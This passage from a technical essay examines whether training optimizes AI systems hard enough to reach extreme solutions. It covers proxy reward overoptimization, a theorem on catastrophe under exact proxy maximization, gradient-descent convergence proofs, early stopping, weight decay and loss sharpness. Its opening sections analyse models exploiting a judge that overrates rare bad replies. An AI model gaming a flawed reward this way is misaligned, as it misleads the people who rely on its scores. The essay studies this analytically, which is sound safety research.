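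Gao's gold scores did eventually fall, even though reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a proxy's errors are not independent of true quality, and that the replies it overrates most tend to be bad. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case where a judge mistakenly prefers a rare kind of bad reply. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad in this way. Someone who checks 100 typical replies has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, so the judge looks accurate. Optimization that multiplies the odds of a bad reply by 1,100 makes 52% of replies bad, with a KL divergence of only 2.9 nats. No reward here is large, let alone heavy-tailed. This seems a more realistic danger for current systems than the one described by the heavy-tail theorem, because it requires only that the judge overrate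 a rare kind of bad reply.

### Exact maximization and catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that has no KL limit and maximizes the proxy exactly. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the best average true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the true reward that results when a fully informed agent maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. They assume this is much lower, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target.

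The main theorem applies when the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and are also independent of which outcomes the environment makes attainable. The agent must also know the environment and follow the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy must then contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and D is a KL divergence that grows as the second baseline approaches zero.

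With a threshold of 0.5 and a second baseline of about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs 4 billion bits. A comparison between two replies supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. D is divided by p because any particular safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify a very long list of alternatives.

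The first condition is the least realistic because people's preferences generalize. Someone who objects to one flooded workshop will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a true reward, and argue that the amount of information required would still be prohibitive. But they assume that similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together. If most groups contained at least one attainable outcome, p would be much larger and much less information would be required.

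They then replace the exact maximizer with an agent that trades off proxy reward against KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. However tight the limit on the proxy's information, some proxy within that limit lets this agent beat the first baseline at some strength of optimization. This requires only that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this result "Goldilocks' Law". It doesn't identify the right strength, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny.

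The catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes an agent that exactly maximizes its proxy, and that premise is in dispute. They list KL penalties and early stopping as the usual ways to limit an agent's capabilities, and they accept that a system trained with early stopping and then frozen is not explicitly optimizing such an objective in use. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the products of gradient training. But falling slightly short of the maximum would not make an agent much safer. In their model, an agent that surveyed every attainable outcome and chose the thousandth-best by the proxy would presumably do about as badly as one that chose the best, because the proxy contains so little information about either outcome. The limited agent does well because it stays close to policies that were harmless to begin with.

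## Whether gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the training loss

No real training run optimizes its objective exactly, but some supervised learning runs come very close. In supervised learning, each training example has a correct answer and the lowest possible loss is often zero, so we can check how close a run came.

A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. At a local minimum, no nearby setting has a lower loss. If a distant setting does, the local minimum is called "spurious". At a saddle point, the slopes are all zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Plain gradient descent stops at any of these points because it moves only where there is a slope.

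Sutherland's lecture notes *Optimization* (2024) describe a one-weight network on which gradient descent can get stuck. Its single neuron is a ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network should output 1 for the input 1, so the loss is (w − 1)² when w is positive and 1 when w is negative. A run that starts at w = −0.5 has zero gradient and never reaches the global minimum at w = 1. The notes also discuss a network that multiplies two weights, with loss (vw − 1)², which has a saddle at v = w = 0. From there, raising both weights by 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.98, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 increases it to 1.02. Gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle, but it can take exponentially long to get past one.

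Whether such traps matter depends heavily on the network's size. A network is overparameterized if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, which in practice usually means more weights than training examples.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much an overparameterized network can fit by randomizing every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and the other architectures reached at least 99.3%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The team did not retune any settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer. One network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels when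 the team added weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

The probability of guessing all 50,000 labels correctly is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 166,000 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. An ordinary training run got them all right because each label produces its own correction to the weights.

The network trained on random labels scored 9.8% on new images, no better than chance. The same architecture trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but scored about 86% on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this contrast as a puzzle, since one might expect a learner that can fit anything to generalize badly. The contrast means that a perfect training score does not determine how a network behaves on other inputs. That behaviour depends on which of the many global minima training reaches.

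### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent from a random start brings a wide enough network with one hidden layer to zero training loss. The network has m ReLU neurons and is trained on n examples with a squared loss. In the proof, u is the list of the network's n predictions and y is the list of correct answers. The proof has five steps.

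1. It follows the predictions instead of the weights. Each prediction has a gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. Let H be the n × n table of dot products between these gradients. The entry for examples i and j gives how far a step that corrects example j also moves the prediction for example i. After one small step, the errors y − u become approximately (I − ηH)(y − u), where I is the identity matrix.
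2. At a random start, H is an average over many neurons, so in a wide network it is close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs. If no two inputs are parallel, this matrix is positive definite, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue λ is above zero. Every possible pattern of errors then shrinks under the update.
3. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ/2, the total squared error shrinks at every step by at least the factor 1 − ηλ/2.
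4. Errors that shrink this fast leave little for the weights to do. The total distance that any neuron's weights travel is at most proportional to n/(λ√m), so quadrupling the width halves it.
5. A neuron affects H only through which examples switch it on. If its weights barely move, few of these switches flip, H stays close to its starting value, and the condition in step 3 continues to hold. With m large enough, there is no first step at which the argument could break down.

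For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60°, the diagonal entries of the limiting matrix are 1/2, because a random neuron is on for a given input half the time, and the off-diagonal entries are 1/6. The eigenvalues are 2/3, for error that is the same on both examples, and 1/3, for error that is opposite on the two. With η = 0.3, each step removes 20% of the shared error and 10% of the opposed error, so about 0.5% of the opposed error remains after 50 steps. If the two inputs were identical, the second eigenvalue would be zero, and training could not give them different outputs.

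Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks and to SGD. They showed that signals neither explode nor vanish in a wide random network, and that this remains true after small changes to the weights. Different inputs also stay distinguishable at every layer, so the corrections for different examples cannot cancel out. A large loss therefore comes with a large gradient everywhere near the starting point, so this region contains no spurious minimum or saddle where training could stop. The weights reach a near-zero loss before they leave the region.

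### The widths these theorems need

The early proofs apply only to very wide networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a companion result for deep networks, works out the width that its own theorem and Allen-Zhu's require. Later proofs require far less width. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) needs a single layer as wide as the number of training examples, n, but its proof does not cover ReLU. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) covers ReLU with one layer whose width is proportional to n, n² or n³, depending on how the weights are initialized. The last column below ignores constants and depth.

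| Source | Network | Width needed for n examples | With a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n³⁰ in every hidden layer | 10¹⁸⁰ |
| Du and colleagues, first paper | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶ | 10³⁶ |
| Du and colleagues, second paper | Deep, with shortcuts between layers, smooth neurons | n⁴ in every layer | 10²⁴ |
| Nguyen | Deep, ReLU | n to n³ in one layer | 10⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
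| *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* | Deep, smooth neurons | n in one layer | 10⁶ |

Real layers are typically thousands or tens of thousands of neurons wide. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomial bounds are too large for practice and say they come mostly from a worst-case analysis. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) also observes that popular networks train faster, and with much less overparameterization, than the theorems suggest. The widths in the theorems are sufficient but not necessary, so a narrower network may still reach zero loss.

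The mismatch is more basic for language models. DeepSeek trained its largest model on about 20 tokens for every weight, so the model is not overparameterized if each token counts as an example. The theorems also assume that no input appears with two different answers, but in ordinary text the same opening words have many continuations. No network can therefore reach zero loss, and practical limits keep language models from reaching even the lowest loss they could attain in principle.

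The proofs also describe an unusual kind of learning, in which the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model built on the patterns its random starting weights respond to. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) named this "lazy training" and showed that essentially any model with adjustable parameters can be trained this way, given a suitable scaling and an output close to zero at the start. The guarantee therefore depends little on anything specific to neural networks. Practical networks learn features, meaning that their inner neurons come to respond to new and useful patterns, such as the shape of an ear or the subject of a sentence. This requires the gradient similarities in H to change, whereas the proofs rely on them staying nearly fixed.

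There is some evidence that the helpful geometry extends beyond what the proofs cover. Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the path SGD took on CIFAR-10. The weights had left the region the theorem covers, but the gradient was still large enough, and following it reduced the loss.

### Theory that allows features to change

An older approach, called "mean-field", treats the neurons of a very wide layer as a cloud of particles that move during training. It allows features to change, and *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) says it gives global convergence for two-layer networks. *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025) notes that most such results cover only two or three layers. Its own theorem covers any number of hidden layers, but for block coordinate descent, which optimizes one block of variables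 at a time, rather than for gradient descent.

The most general recent result is in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026). It covers multi-layer transformers, the architecture behind language models, and requires only one layer to be wider than the number of examples times the size of each output. Wang proves that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point from almost every starting point, and that every stationary point is a global minimum except those in a set of weight settings with zero volume.

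Wang says plainly that this result does not prove that transformers reach the global minimum. A run that never enters the exceptional set can still approach a stationary point inside it. The theorem guarantees a small gradient and relates it to the loss by |∇L|² ≥ cL, but c depends on the current weights and can shrink during training. If c has fallen to 0.0001, a gradient of length 0.01 is compatible with any loss up to 1. The theorem also assumes a squared loss, a fixed learning rate and gradients computed on all the data at once. Wang leaves SGD, Adam and Muon to future work.

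Proofs that gradient training reaches a global minimum for transformers rely on other restrictions. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that the distance to a global minimum shrinks by a constant factor per step if the initial weights and step size meet certain conditions. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer recovers the rule used by a "teacher" model that labelled its data. Its loss falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps, and the paper proves that this rate is exact, so halving the loss requires doubling the total number of steps. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a single-layer transformer cannot match its teacher perfectly, but training still converges quickly to the best available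 weights. None of these results covers a deep transformer of practical size that learns features under the noisy, adaptive optimizers engineers use.

### Cases where gradient descent fails

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied about the simplest problem on which a ReLU network could fail. They trained one network to match the outputs of a target network of the same form with k neurons. If the trained network also has k neurons, it can match the target exactly. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each network size and used exact computer arithmetic to confirm that the runs that got stuck were at spurious minima, which are local minima with a higher loss than the global minimum.

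| Neurons in target | Stuck, same size as target | Stuck, one extra neuron | Stuck, two or more extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

With 20 neurons in both the target network and the trained network, 94% of runs got stuck. The experiments stopped at 20 neurons, so they don't show how many spare neurons a larger target would require.

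In one of the local minima for six neurons, five neurons have each nearly matched a different target neuron. The sixth points partly away from the remaining target, and any small change that turns it toward that target increases the loss. The stuck runs missed the global minimum but did not stop far above it. Their average loss was 0.025 with six neurons and 0.033 with 20, whereas always guessing the target's average output would give losses of about 1.0 and 3.4. Training had therefore removed about 98% of the constant guess's error with six neurons and 99% with 20.

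*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) proves that noise can also make SGD converge to a local maximum of the loss, at least in constructed cases. For example, suppose a single weight w has the loss ½xw², where x is 1 or −1.2 with equal probability at each step. The average loss is −0.05w², which is highest at w = 0. With a learning rate of 1, a step with x = 1 sets w to 0, where it stays, and a step with x = −1.2 multiplies w by 2.2. After ten steps, 99.9% of runs are stuck at the maximum, even though the average of w over all runs has grown by 10% a step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two kinds of step multiply w by 0.9 and 1.12. The product of these factors is slightly above 1, so a typical run slowly moves away from the maximum. SGD settles at the maximum in this example only if the learning rate is above 1/6, because the product is above 1 at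 any lower rate.

Parity is a harder case. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label says whether the number of ones in k secret positions is odd or even. With n = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 possible sets of positions, and with k = 10 about 17 trillion. In principle, a modest number of examples is enough to identify the right set. But a guess that gets all but one of the positions right predicts the label no better than a coin flip, so the gradient gives almost no indication of which guesses are close. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that a variety of networks do learn such parities, in a number of steps that is roughly n raised to a multiple of k. This is close to a known lower limit for a broad class of algorithms. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. The paper showed that SGD makes progress during the flat period rather than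 searching blindly, because a small difference in the gradient steadily strengthens the weights on the right positions, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that training has stalled.

### How training can be hard in theory and easy in practice

Computer scientists have also proved that training is hard in general. Allen-Zhu and colleagues credit Blum and Rivest with the first proof, some thirty years earlier, that learning a neural network is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, including gradient descent, can solve every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

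Blum and Rivest's result is compatible with the random-label experiment because the two concern different problems. They fixed a tiny network of three neurons and asked whether any weights make it fit the data. That question can be very hard to answer when an adversary chooses the data, but in practice engineers can make the network bigger instead of keeping it fixed. Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 100,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in their networks. A perfect fit exists once the network is this large, so the remaining question is whether gradient descent finds one.

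Gradient descent can easily reach the global minimum of the training loss even when learning the intended task is nearly impossible. In the parity problem, for example, the theorems above guarantee that a wide enough network can memorize the labels of a fixed set of inputs, just as it memorizes random labels. Gradient descent needs so many steps there to find the rule that also labels new inputs correctly.

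Gradient descent also succeeds routinely in part because engineers choose which networks to use. Du and colleagues note in their paper on deep networks that deeper networks used to be harder to train, until shortcuts between layers allowed engineers to train networks ten times as deep. Engineers tend to abandon designs that get stuck in training, so the networks in use are biased towards those that gradient descent can optimize.

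For the argument about extreme optima, this evidence rules out a general claim that local search is too weak to fully optimize an objective. In overparameterized networks, it often reaches the global minimum of the training loss. But the optimum of a supervised objective is unusual because a network with zero loss gives the labeled answer to every training input, and it cannot score any better by doing something its designers never imagined. If those answers are good, any extreme behavior would have to appear on inputs outside the training set.

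### Why the guarantee does not extend to reward

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible outputs y. The convergence proofs do not directly apply to this objective, because they track the errors on n fixed examples with known answers and require the n × n matrix H to stay nearly constant. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own data, so there is no fixed set of examples. The reward for an output does not show which output would have been better, and an action that the policy almost never takes contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

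Theorists have proved global convergence for some simple versions of the problem. In these, the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every situation, and training uses exact gradients that account for all actions, even rarely tried ones. Language models meet neither condition, because they use the same weights in all situations and their training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples.

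Training from human feedback involves two kinds of optimization problem. The first is fitting a proxy reward model to people's comparisons, which is supervised learning on a finite dataset. A large enough network might fit every consistent comparison, and a loss that approaches zero can be recognized as close to the global minimum. The second is optimizing a policy against that reward model, which means searching over outputs that nobody has listed. The highest attainable reward is usually unknown, so a reward that has stopped rising may be at the maximum or far below it.

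## Compute limits, early stopping and weight decay

Most training runs stop before reaching the global minimum, even where gradient descent could reach it. Engineers have a fixed amount of computation, they usually shrink the weights during training, and noise in the gradients keeps the loss above its lowest value. Whether these limits make extreme solutions less likely depends on which solutions they keep training from reaching.

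### What early stopping leaves out

The simplest case is a bowl-shaped loss that curves more in some directions than in others. Along one direction the loss is ½s(w − w\*)², where w\* is the best value of the weight and s is the curvature. The slope is s(w − w\*), so each step of gradient descent removes a fraction ηs of the remaining distance. A weight that starts at 0 has covered this share of the distance to w\* after k steps:

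share learned = 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ ≈ 1 − e^(−ηks)

With a step size of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, the distance to the minimum halves at every step, and nothing measurable remains after 1,000 steps. With a curvature of 0.001, each step removes 0.05% of the remaining distance, and 1,000 steps cover 39% of the initial distance.

Penalizing large weights has a similar effect to early stopping. Adding ½λw² to the loss moves the minimum to where the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, a share s/(s + λ) of the way from zero to w\*. Setting this equal to the share that early stopping reaches gives the equivalent penalty strength in each direction, λ = s/(e^(ηks) − 1). In a flat direction ηks is small, so e^(ηks) − 1 is close to ηks and λ is close to 1/(ηk). In this example that is 1/500, or 0.002.

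| Curvature | Learned after 1,000 steps | Learned with a penalty of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The match is rough in the middle of the range, where early stopping hardly shrinks the weights along a direction that the penalty still shrinks. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that in linear regression with infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times the error with the matching penalty. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that a stopped run exactly solves some penalized problem, whatever learning rates it used.

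Short training therefore leaves out the directions that change the loss least, provided that the optimum is about equally far away in all directions. At a distance of 1, reaching the optimum lowers the loss by 0.0005 in the direction of curvature 0.001, compared with 0.5 in the direction of curvature 1. But if the optimum in the flat direction is 100 units away, reaching it lowers the loss by 5. The same 1,000 steps then move the weight 39 units and achieve 63% of that reduction.

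Adam and Muon weaken the effect further because their step size depends much less on how steep the slope is, so both should learn flat directions sooner than the table suggests.

Two papers bear on whether extreme solutions lie in flat directions. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, describe gradients on classification tasks as largely confined to a few steep directions, about one per class, with most of the weight space unexplored. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied the flat directions in language models by removing the parts of a 7-billion-weight model's matrices along which the loss, averaged over many texts, curves least. The model then recited much less memorized text and got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but its logical reasoning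 largely survived. The directions a memorized passage depends on strongly affect the loss on that passage, but they differ from passage to passage, so the average curvature along any one of them is low.

An extreme behaviour that appears only on rare inputs would probably also look flat, as would an exception that the designers wanted, such as refusing one unusual request. A short training run might not learn either. An extreme behaviour that raises the score on every input, like the string of exclamation marks in the customer service example, should have a steep slope and be among the first things learned. Merullo's model had learned facts and arithmetic before it lost them, so ordinary pretraining reaches well into the flat directions.

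### Weight decay as a limit on pressure

AdamW applies its weight penalty separately from the gradient. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a λ of 0.1 as a kind of default. NVIDIA used that value for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with a peak learning rate of 0.00045. At that rate, each step shrinks every weight by 0.0045%, and a weight that the gradient no longer pushes halves in about 15,000 steps. The whole run took about a million steps, so only patterns that the gradient kept reinforcing could last. Training for longer weakens the effect of early stopping but not that of weight decay.

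When the slope is steady, Adam pushes a weight outward by about η per step and decay pulls it back by ηλw, so the weight stops growing at 1/λ. With the default decay of 0.1, this limit is 10, which is far above the typical weight in a language model and so only loosely constrains any single weight. It still keeps weights, and therefore a classifier's confidence, from growing forever. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proves that training does not converge with constant weight decay but does converge when the decay is suitably scaled.

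Weight decay can help optimization as well as restrain it. Han and colleagues note that in single-pass pretraining it mainly helps optimization stay stable and converge. In their experiments with 20 tokens per weight, weight decay values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave a lower loss on held-out text than the default. With 140 tokens per weight, the default gave the lowest loss, but a model trained with 0.3 did better after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task.

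### Why language-model pretraining stops short

Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, whereas a network that memorizes random labels sees each image many times. Language models therefore have little opportunity to memorize any particular passage, and their loss on each new batch is close to their loss on unseen text. The average loss cannot fall below the entropy of text, which is above zero because the same opening words can have many continuations. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to small models' losses, extrapolated to unlimited data, and estimated a floor of 1.89 to 1.96 nats per token. By their fits, halving the gap between the loss and that floor would take about 19 times as much data.

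Budgets stop training well above even the loss that a given model could reach. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss of a model with N weights after S steps as

L = (a/N)^0.076 + (b/S)^0.76

where a and b are constants. The first term is the loss the model would have if it trained to convergence, and the second is the excess from stopping early. For a given batch size, compute is proportional to N × S, so 1% more weights costs the same as 1% more steps. The extra weights lower the first term by 0.076%, and the extra steps lower the second by 0.76%. The best split makes these two reductions equal, which happens when the second term is a tenth of the first. The most efficient run therefore stops about 10% above its converged loss. By the same formula, training a smaller model to within 2% of convergence would take nearly three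 times the compute to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues put it as "Convergence is inefficient".

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found instead that the number of weights and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. Its 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher with the same training compute. The paper's formula for the loss adds the entropy of text, a term for the model's limited size, and a term for not training to convergence. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) corrected the formula's fitted constants.

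Developers now often train far past that point, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that this is the best use of compute once the budget includes sampling many answers per question. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by 2025 recent models with downloadable weights were using 20 times Chinchilla's ratio of training data to active weights (those used to process any one token). Nemotron 3 Super has about 12 billion active weights and trained on 25 trillion tokens, about 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. Such a model gets much closer to its own minimum than a compute-optimal one would, although a larger model's minimum would be lower.

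### The noise floor and the final drop

Suppose the error in the slope estimated from each batch has variance σ². In the bowl-shaped example, the weight ends up jittering around w\* with a variance V, and each step multiplies that variance by (1 − ηs)² and adds η²σ². Solving V = (1 − ηs)²V + η²σ² gives the average loss above the minimum:

½sV = ησ²/(4 − 2ηs), or about ησ²/4 when ηs is small

More steps at the same learning rate do not reduce this excess, but a lower learning rate does. With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, each direction that has had time to settle adds about 0.025 to the loss. Lowering η a hundredfold reduces that to 0.00025. Starting with the lower rate would be a poor choice, however, because progress along flat directions would be a hundred times slower.

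Many engineers therefore keep the learning rate high for most of a run and lower it at the end. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens and lowered the rate a hundredfold over the last 5 trillion. In such runs the loss stays high for a long time and then drops sharply. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides while moving quickly downstream. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the river, and the loss then reflects how far downstream they have moved.

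The picture is a conjecture, but Wen and colleagues found some direct evidence for it. The loss along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase dips and then rises, as it would between opposite hillsides, while the loss between two checkpoints from the final phase falls steadily. A toy model of word pairs learned predictable continuations, such as facts, during the constant-rate phase and improved its probabilities for uncertain ones during the final phase.

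Averaging several checkpoints also cancels some of the noise. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA averaged checkpoints with weights that imitated a falling learning rate, to evaluate the model during training. The final drop in loss can also have other causes. In the run behind *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil language model, the learning rate, the data mix and the length of the texts all changed at once, so the loss curve does not show how much each change contributed. Still, the loss at a high learning rate probably understates how far training has got.

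### Too little data, and too much training

Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. To study training when data is scarce, they gave models only 200 million tokens and placed no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, repeating the data too often or making the model too large eventually raised the loss on held-out text. The best weight decay for their larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the default. With weight decay tuned, larger models kept improving, towards an extrapolated loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the extrapolated loss to 3.17. The standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match that.

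*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect with 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay lowered the held-out loss of a 257-million-weight model from 3.88 to 3.42. Also training on randomly masked copies of the text helped further, about as much as having 1.3 times the data in the larger experiments. Scarce data harmed larger models more. Here, limiting how closely the model fits its training set brings it closer to the lowest loss on text in general.

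Very long training can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. In smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline after fine-tuning in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

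Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens. In one 3-billion-weight model, the damage from fine-tuning and the model's sensitivity to noise both jumped just when the learning rate began to fall. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The number of tokens probably matters too, because Springer's smaller models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the longer-trained ones were more fragile. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changing pretraining to reduce the damage. The models lost ordinary abilities when modified rather than finding strange ways to score well, so none of this resembles an extreme optimum.

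### Whether larger budgets remove the limits

Early stopping is a budget choice, so the limit it sets will loosen as budgets grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. With 100 times as many steps, the direction of curvature 0.001 is fully learned, and the direction that is 39% learned is the one with curvature 0.00001. Longer training will eventually reach a solution that is out of reach only because it is slow to learn.

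Developers do not spend all of a larger budget on longer runs, partly because runs longer than about nine months are poor value, by Epoch AI's estimate. In Kaplan's formula, an efficient run stops when its loss is 10% above its converged loss, whatever the budget. This constant gap gives little reassurance about extreme solutions, which depend on the loss a model reaches. The converged loss falls as models grow, so a larger model stopped early can reach a lower loss than a small one trained to convergence.

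A larger compute budget does not lower the entropy of text, and a shortage of data may lead engineers to use stronger weight decay. But they generally choose the weight decay that gives the best held-out loss, so it limits memorization without making the model worse at the objective they care about. They could use more weight decay or stop training earlier, but the model would perform somewhat worse. This would improve safety only if it removed extreme solutions before useful ones, which none of these experiments tested.

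## Flat regions, sharp minima and which solutions can be reached

A larger training budget reduces the effect of stopping early, but it doesn't change the shape of the loss around a solution. If extreme optima were isolated points surrounded by much worse weight settings, gradient training might miss them however long it ran.

A low-loss region is a connected set of weight settings around a solution whose loss is about as low as the solution's. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at a point. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Local volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution fall in a region that behaves like a given trained network.

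Along a direction with curvature s, the loss rises by ε at a distance of √(2ε/s) from the minimum, so 23% more curvature makes the low-loss region 10% narrower. The region's volume depends on the product of its widths in all directions, so making it 10% narrower in each of a million directions leaves 0.9^1,000,000 of the volume, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁵⁷. By comparison, a millionfold increase in curvature along a single direction only reduces the volume by a factor of 1,000. A solution that is very sharp in one direction can therefore have a much larger volume than one that is slightly narrower in every direction.

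### The stability limit

In the bowl-shaped example used for early stopping, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. If the curvature s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, the distance shrinks by 10% a step, but at 210 it grows by 10% a step, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

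Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training hovers near this limit, even though real losses are not simple bowls. They computed each gradient on all the data, which removes the noise from batches. In a small image classifier trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training recovered, although classical theory gives no reason to expect this. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. In another run, they cut the learning rate so that the limit rose from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately started climbing towards 300.

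The step size evidently limited the sharpness. When the team trained a larger network with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. They did not know why sharpness tends to rise, or whether sharp solutions differ from flat ones in any important way.

Later theory explains why training does not diverge. In a valley with the loss ½bx², the floor is at x = 0 and the weight b sets how steep the sides are. The slope with respect to b is ½x², which is zero on the floor and 0.005 at both x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. A run that bounces between the two sides therefore lowers b at every step and moves to where the valley is wider. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) derive the general version in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. If the weights are displaced by x along the steepest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of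 the sharpness. Swings in either direction therefore reduce the sharpness, and doubling their size quadruples the effect. In this example, if the loss along the valley floor fell by 0.005 for every extra unit of curvature, swings of 0.1 would offset the tendency to sharpen.

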